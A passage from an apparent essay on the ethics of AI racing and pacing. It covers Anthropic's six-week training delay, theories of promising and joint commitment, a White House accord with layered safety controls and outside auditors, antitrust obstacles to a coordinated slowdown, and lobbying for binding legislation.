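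Amodei's story about recruits may even count against using Version B to defend racing. If good engineers prefer careful employers, a company that visibly slowed down might attract more of them and gain influence. The defence works only if influence comes mainly from having one of the best models, but the recruits he describes came because of Anthropic's practices. And if rivals copied Anthropic's strong commitment, they might also copy a weaker one.

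### A delay of six weeks

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no safety incident had prompted the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

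Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay in training its latest model substantial. His reason, reported in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, is that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, reports a model in which the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The estimate is much shorter than six weeks mainly because Anthropic's other research continued while the training run was delayed.

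Both could be right, because a six-week delay might lose a company much of its lead without postponing the danger by much. If so, most of the benefit comes from what Anthropic did with the time. For example, stronger security makes it harder for a careless developer to steal a model, which helps even if no rival slows down.

Outsiders cannot easily check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it had delayed a training run by more than a month. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but notes that two new models still came out on schedule in November.

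Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, which makes it harder to argue that any unilateral delay would ruin a developer. The rise doesn't show that investors reward caution, because funds that track a stock index had to buy the shares that day.

Lifland would go much further. He thinks AI research and development should pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and that the two countries should then negotiate a slowdown. If China proved determined to race regardless, he thinks the United States should resume development only as fast as it must to avoid losing. Similarly, a company in Version B should race only once it has good evidence that the others will.

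Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make later models more capable. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic did this throughout the coming period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects that rule to delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

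So Anthropic is waiting less than a quarter as long as its own chief executive thinks everyone should. Murphy's view does not justify the difference. If each company would owe a 60-day wait when all complied, and the wait keeps a company from endangering people, then Anthropic owes 60 days now. To defend a shorter wait, Anthropic would have to show that waiting 60 days while the others did not would make the world less safe. It might well lose its lead by waiting two months, but in Version A a company can fall behind and still make everyone safer.

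## What promises and agreements between rivals add

Suppose the three invented companies each decide separately to wait 60 days before using a new model to build the next one. If A stops waiting after 30 days, B and C may think it reckless, but they could accuse it of breaking its word only if the three had agreed to wait. An agreement creates duties between rivals who otherwise owe one another very little. It also avoids much of the dispute about whether an unorganised group can have duties, since few people doubt that a company can make a promise.

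### How agreeing changes what companies owe

Margaret Gilbert's *Walking Together* (1990) begins with two people out for a walk together. If one draws ahead without a word, the other may call him back, and neither may just wander off. Strangers walking side by side have no such claims on each other. Gilbert attributes the difference to what she calls a joint commitment. Each walker openly shows that he is ready to commit, with the other, to walking together, and both know this. A person can cancel a private decision by changing his mind, but the walkers can cancel a joint commitment only together, and until they do, each owes it to the other to do his part in the walk.

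Gilbert does not think a joint commitment requires a signature or a court. If the heads of all three companies publicly said they were ready to pace together, and each knew the others had said so, she could say that they were already jointly committed. B could then demand that A pace because A owed it to B. Collins would deny that the three had made a decision as a group, but she could still accept that each had made a promise.

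In *What We Owe to Each Other*, T. M. Scanlon explains the obligation to keep promises by the assurance they give. His principle is roughly that if A deliberately leads B to expect that A will do something, knowing that B wants to be sure of it, and both understand what A is doing, then A must do it unless B releases A or A has a special justification. People have good reason to want assurances they can rely on, and the principle burdens only those who choose to give them.

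Scanlon imagines two strangers on opposite banks of a river, each of whom has lost a weapon on the other's side. One conveys that he will return the other's weapon if he gets his own back. They share no custom of promising, but he would still wrong the other if he took his own weapon and walked away. On this account, American and Chinese developers could make morally binding promises to each other even though they have no common court.

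In Version A, a broken promise would reduce the profits of the companies that relied on it. If company A races after B and C have paced because they trusted its promise, B and C can each expect a profit of $20.5 billion. That is $6.5 billion less than if nobody had promised anything and all three had raced.

Scanlon's account has trouble with promises that nobody believes. If B thinks A's word is worthless, and A knows it, A can hardly think it has assured B of anything, yet A still seems bound. Gilbert also objected in 2004 that Scanlon's principle shows at most that A ought to keep the promise, not that B has a right to have it kept. Her own account handles both points better. But she doesn't consider the obligations of joint commitment moral requirements in the usual sense, so she leaves open how much they should weigh against other duties. Scanlon's explanation is more useful on that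 question, because a promise matters more when others give up more by relying on it.

### Joint, parallel and conditional promises

Companies make parallel promises when each promises to control its own conduct. If company B breaks its promise, company A has still kept its own. In a joint promise, the companies promise to do one thing together, such as keeping the total risk at 1 percent. The public could then hold A to account for the total, just as David can hold the whole piano trio to account if it promised to paint his house and left it half painted. If B broke the joint promise, A would have to do something about it.

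Developers often prefer a promise that is conditional on what others do. For example, A, B and C might each promise to pace if the other two do. Such promises achieve very little, even though they sound fair, because all three companies could race for years without breaking them. Each company can race or pace, so there are eight possible patterns, and somebody breaks a promise only in the three where exactly one company races. In four of the other five, at least two companies race, and the chance of catastrophe in Version A is 9 or 10 percent.

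Gilbert raised a similar difficulty in *Is an Agreement an Exchange of Promises?* (1993). If the parties exchange unconditional promises, one remains bound even after the other defaults, which is not how people usually understand an agreement. If each promise depends on the other party's performance, neither has to act first. Gilbert concludes that an agreement is a joint decision, which binds all the parties at once.

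Careful drafting can avoid much of the problem without her theory. A could promise to pace from 1 March if B and C sign the same promise by then. Once all three have signed, each must pace. They could add a clause that releases a company if its rivals cheat. In Version B, that clause should release A only when both rivals are racing, because if B races while C paces, A would raise the risk from 9 to 11 percent by racing too. In Version A, the companies should leave the clause out, since each company's pacing lowers the risk whatever the others do.

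The effect of a promise depends on what the companies want. In Version B, companies that care only about the risk should pace if each thinks there is even a modest chance that the others will, so a partly credible promise may be enough to persuade them. Companies that care only about profit would break an agreement that had no penalty. In Version A, a $15 billion penalty for racing would make pacing more profitable whatever the others did.

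### What the developers have undertaken

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The promise was unilateral, and OpenAI made it to the public rather than to any rival.

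The clause was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but its practical standing is doubtful. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles in April, and OpenAI (2026) named them in its June policy agenda as the guide to its work. Euronews (2026) noted that they do not mention stepping aside. Altman wrote only that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before proceeding. That prediction commits OpenAI to much less than the clause does.

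On Scanlon's account, a company can't release itself from a promise by publishing a newer document that leaves it out. But the charter clause may never apply, because OpenAI decides which projects count as value-aligned, and its president, Greg Brockman, may think the race is over. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* reports that when Brockman was asked about AGI at a product launch in September, he answered, "For me personally, I do think we're there." If he is right, no other project can get close to AGI before OpenAI does.

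In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They promise nothing on behalf of their employers, although Amodei and several other senior executives signed. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories don't call for a pause and don't all agree with one another. Danny Sawyer of Google signed despite thinking that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good.

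The letter may still have helped. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed it to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Gilbert holds that a joint commitment requires both common knowledge and an expression by each party that it is ready to commit. The companies' replies did not express that readiness. OpenAI answered that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

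Anthropic had gone a little further in June. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes an essay from Anthropic's research institute: "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. The condition is clear, but Anthropic is predicting what it would do rather than promising to do it.

In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps:

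- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access, much like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic has committed to only one of the three steps, giving evaluators access, and it did so unconditionally. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it was starting similar work with four outside organisations, so two rivals are now doing this in parallel. The other two steps remain proposals. On the day Amodei published further plans in November, Altman and Brockman also called for shared limits on how capable AI may become, but Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek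 Verdi* notes that they proposed no way to enforce those limits.

OpenAI and Anthropic came closer to exchanging legally binding promises in September, when they negotiated a contract to test each other's commercial models. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026), neither company would have kept the data it collected. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the deal had collapsed after reaching the contract stage. The contract would not have slowed either company down, so its failure suggests that a binding agreement about speed would be very hard to reach.

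### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence alongside President Trump. Five represented the frontier developers on Epoch's list: Amodei for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for SpaceXAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Sundar Pichai for Google. The sixth was Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia.

The accord calls for four layers of controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A company must monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and must ensure that models do not break into other systems. An internal team must check that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator must assess them. An independent committee of the board must oversee this work and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

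The accord sets no penalties and, the Hindustan Times reports, is not legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding", which makes sense because most promises have no legal force, yet breaking them is usually wrong. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reports that the signatories declared that each of their companies was committed to the controls whether or not the law required them, and that the controls would give customers and the public confidence. This is the kind of assurance Scanlon has in mind. A signatory that quietly dismissed its outside auditor would wrong the people it had assured, even though no regulator could fine it.

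Most of the accord consists of parallel promises, since the signatories agreed that every company is responsible for "its own technology". If Meta had no internal audit team, Google would not have broken any promise. Their one joint commitment was to meet regularly and develop safety standards. On Gilbert's account, each company owes it to the others to keep taking part.

The accord doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. It could delay a release indirectly, because a company that finds a serious problem has to fix it, but each company largely decides what counts as a problem. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

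| Text | Kind of undertaking | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter clause | One company's conditional promise | Competing with a careful project that came close to AGI first |
| Employees' letter | Request to a government | Nothing |
| Amodei's plan for evaluators | One company's unconditional promise | Refusing the evaluators access |
| Amodei's other two steps | Proposals | Nothing |
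| The accord's four layers | Parallel promises | Leaving out a layer |
| The accord's regular meetings | Joint undertaking | Refusing to meet |

A company could keep every one of these undertakings while training new models as fast as it liked, unless another project triggered OpenAI's clause.

Several technology leaders attended the White House meeting without signing, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon. No Chinese developer signed either. A promise binds only those who make it, so the signatories cannot accuse these companies of breaking their word. But the non-signatories have a duty not to endanger the public whether or not they sign anything. If six large companies can have outside auditors, a seventh will find it harder to claim that auditing is impractical.

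### Agreements that the law may forbid

American companies that want to promise one another to slow down face a legal obstacle, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits for competition against their harms, but condemn a few kinds without considering any justification. These include agreements to limit output, and Felstead thinks a court could treat a coordinated pause as one.

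The legal risk depends on how a scheme is designed. Felstead considers one by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then stop work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal agreement to pause is the riskiest version. A version with intermediate risk has each company sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating make a pause more reliable, but they also help to prove that an agreement exists.

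Safety may not be a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as contrary to the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead acknowledges that a court might treat AI safety agreements more leniently because the danger falls on people outside the market, but a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out.

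This danger became concrete on 18 September 2026, when four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Amodei had published his September essay six days before the suit, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis had publicly responded favourably the day it appeared. The plaintiffs have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They contend that the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement in public, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). They want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that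 a judge refused in November to separate SpaceXAI from the case.

The plaintiffs' reasoning resembles Gilbert's, since both treat open declarations of readiness as enough for an agreement. But the executives did not specify a speed, a starting date or a way to tell whether a company had complied. At most, they jointly committed themselves to a general aim. If the companies defend themselves by denying any agreement, they will also concede that none of them owes the others a slowdown.

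Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed that the company had been talking to Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite the waiver request as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, and the talks as evidence that they went ahead anyway. If courts accept this reasoning, they will create a bad incentive, because companies will be safer if they never ask whether their plans are lawful. Lehane may be right that the talks needed no waiver, since they seemed to concern cooperation on safety, not a slowdown, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, but an agreement about speed might still be unlawful.

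Felstead wants clearer rules but opposes a general exemption for AI companies. A few companies already dominate much of the industry, and he fears that they could use a broad waiver to hide ordinary collusion. An earlier Lawfare article suggests that officials could instead publish guidance promising to weigh the benefits of good-faith safety research before condemning it. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. Companies could use it to warn one another of dangers, but apparently not to agree on how fast to develop AI.

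### Whether companies could have a duty to break the law

Companies can make an agreement even if it is unlawful, so they can't claim that the law leaves them unable to. But the law does give them a serious reason not to. Antitrust law doesn't let companies decide for themselves when their industry may stop competing, because they would profit from it and many cartels could claim to be serving the public.

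Still, the reason to obey antitrust law has limits. Suppose the three companies have tried everything else and can pace their development only by making an agreement that a court would later condemn. If 100 million subscribers each lost the full value of a $20 monthly subscription for a year as a result, their total loss would be $24 billion, or about $33 for each of the 720 million expected deaths averted. Most of us think a hiker may trespass to reach someone trapped under a tree, so it would be strange if a duty to obey antitrust law outweighed far more lives, including the subscribers' own.

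So unlawful coordination could be obligatory in principle, but it is much harder to show that it is obligatory now. Each company can lawfully slow down by itself and press for legislation, and companies can ask the Justice Department to review a planned agreement. They also can't be sure that a quick, informal pact would hold. If a company broke the law to join a pact that collapsed after a week, it would damage the rule of law without making anyone safer.

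If the companies did run out of lawful options, they should act openly. Rawls thought that people who break a law for reasons of conscience should do so publicly and accept the legal consequences. He was writing about citizens protesting against serious injustice, and his theory is an awkward fit for rich companies, but these conditions suit them well because secret agreements between competitors are especially dangerous. The companies should publish every term of their agreement, restrict it to the danger, and obey a court that orders them to end it.

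A court order would probably count as a special justification in Scanlon's sense, so A could stop performing its promise to B without wronging B. Gilbert thinks that even agreements to do something bad create obligations between the parties, but she accepts that other considerations can outweigh those obligations. Either way, the order would end only the agreement. In Version A, A would still have to pace, because it owes that to the public with or without B.

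### The charge that restraint protects the leaders

Adam Smith warned in 1776 that when people in the same trade meet, even for amusement, they tend to conspire against the public. The signatories of the White House accord have agreed to meet regularly. It is reasonable to suspect that a slowdown would suit them, since they could save money on computing power, keep charging for their existing models and worry less about new competitors. The engineers in the Supreme Court case also cited safety to defend their ban on competitive bidding, which protected their fees.

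Several groups of outsiders have made this complaint. The subscribers' lead lawyer objects to "private self-serving agreements" among the most powerful technology companies, although Stan notes that the subscribers do not allege in their lawsuit that the safety concerns are fake. Chinese journalists, quoted in Finance.ua's *Користувачі ChatGPT, Claude, Grok та Gemini подали позов проти розробників ШІ*, compared the proposed American agreement to a club that writes its rules before announcing the guest list. Amodei's essay gave them some grounds, since he wants to preserve America's lead over China. According to another Lawfare article, some AI laws apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, but start-ups dispute that this spares them higher compliance costs.

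One way to test the charge is to ask whether the companies would want the same restraint if there were no danger. In the three-company example they would have no reason to, because they gain from pacing together only by lowering the risk of catastrophe. A cartel, by contrast, profits by taking money from its customers.

Actual developers might fail this test. If pacing saved each of them $10 billion on computing power, they would have a reason to agree even if the danger were imaginary. Pacing could still be right, since a company can profit from doing what it should. But because of this incentive, the companies should not decide how dangerous their models are or how long a slowdown lasts. An agreement could require them to spend the savings on safety work and forbid them to discuss prices or customers with each other.

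What an agreement limits also determines which companies it favours. A cap on the capability of the most advanced models lets companies that are behind catch up, while a restriction on who may train large models preserves the leaders' advantage. Limits should therefore apply to dangerous capabilities, whoever develops them, and new companies should be able to join on the same terms. A start-up that trained a model above the limit would have to slow down too, and it could fairly complain if testing cost it a much larger share of its revenue than it cost larger companies. The tests should then be subsidised rather than the start-up exempted, because a small company's model can be just as dangerous.

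### Asking for a law instead

If the companies are not allowed to agree among themselves to slow down, they can ask the government to require them to. Felstead regards legislation as the cleanest solution, though he thought in June that it was unlikely soon. If a statute required developers to stop at specified levels of capability, they would be obeying the law, not conspiring. The statute could also set penalties and apply to American companies that never signed the White House accord.

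Asking for such a law is much safer than making a private agreement. Under the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, antitrust law generally does not apply to genuine efforts to persuade the government, even when competitors make them together. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the subscribers do not object to the companies asking for regulation. Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that they also do not object to a company slowing down by itself. They object to "collective restraint" that the companies arrange privately.

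The companies therefore still have a duty to seek binding rules when the law bans them from coordinating directly, and the ban makes that duty more important. If they ought to reduce the total risk together and one way of doing so is illegal, they should use another that is legal. The reasons for the duty don't depend on a private agreement either. Hobbes asks for a sincere effort to get others to comply, Wringe wants each member of a group to promote the organisation the group needs, and even Rawls's undemanding duty to help set up just institutions would cover supporting a bill. Lobbying costs a frontier developer very little compared with slowing down alone.

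Public officials have asked for cooperation too. In a statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI called on the companies to "work together" to eliminate the risk of catastrophe. This appeal doesn't protect the companies from a federal antitrust suit, so they could reasonably respond by asking Congress for a law that does.

A company could support regulation without doing much to fulfil this duty, for example by backing a bill that would change nothing. In November, Amodei outlined legislation that would limit how fast AI improves itself and require risk assessments and outside testing. OpenAI supports a framework proposed by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and is open to a Senate proposal that would require safeguards and give the government a role in testing. These measures would be worthwhile, but if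 the collective obligation is to pace development, companies should also support a rule about pace, even if they would lose their lead. They should not use Congress's inaction as a reason to race in the meantime.
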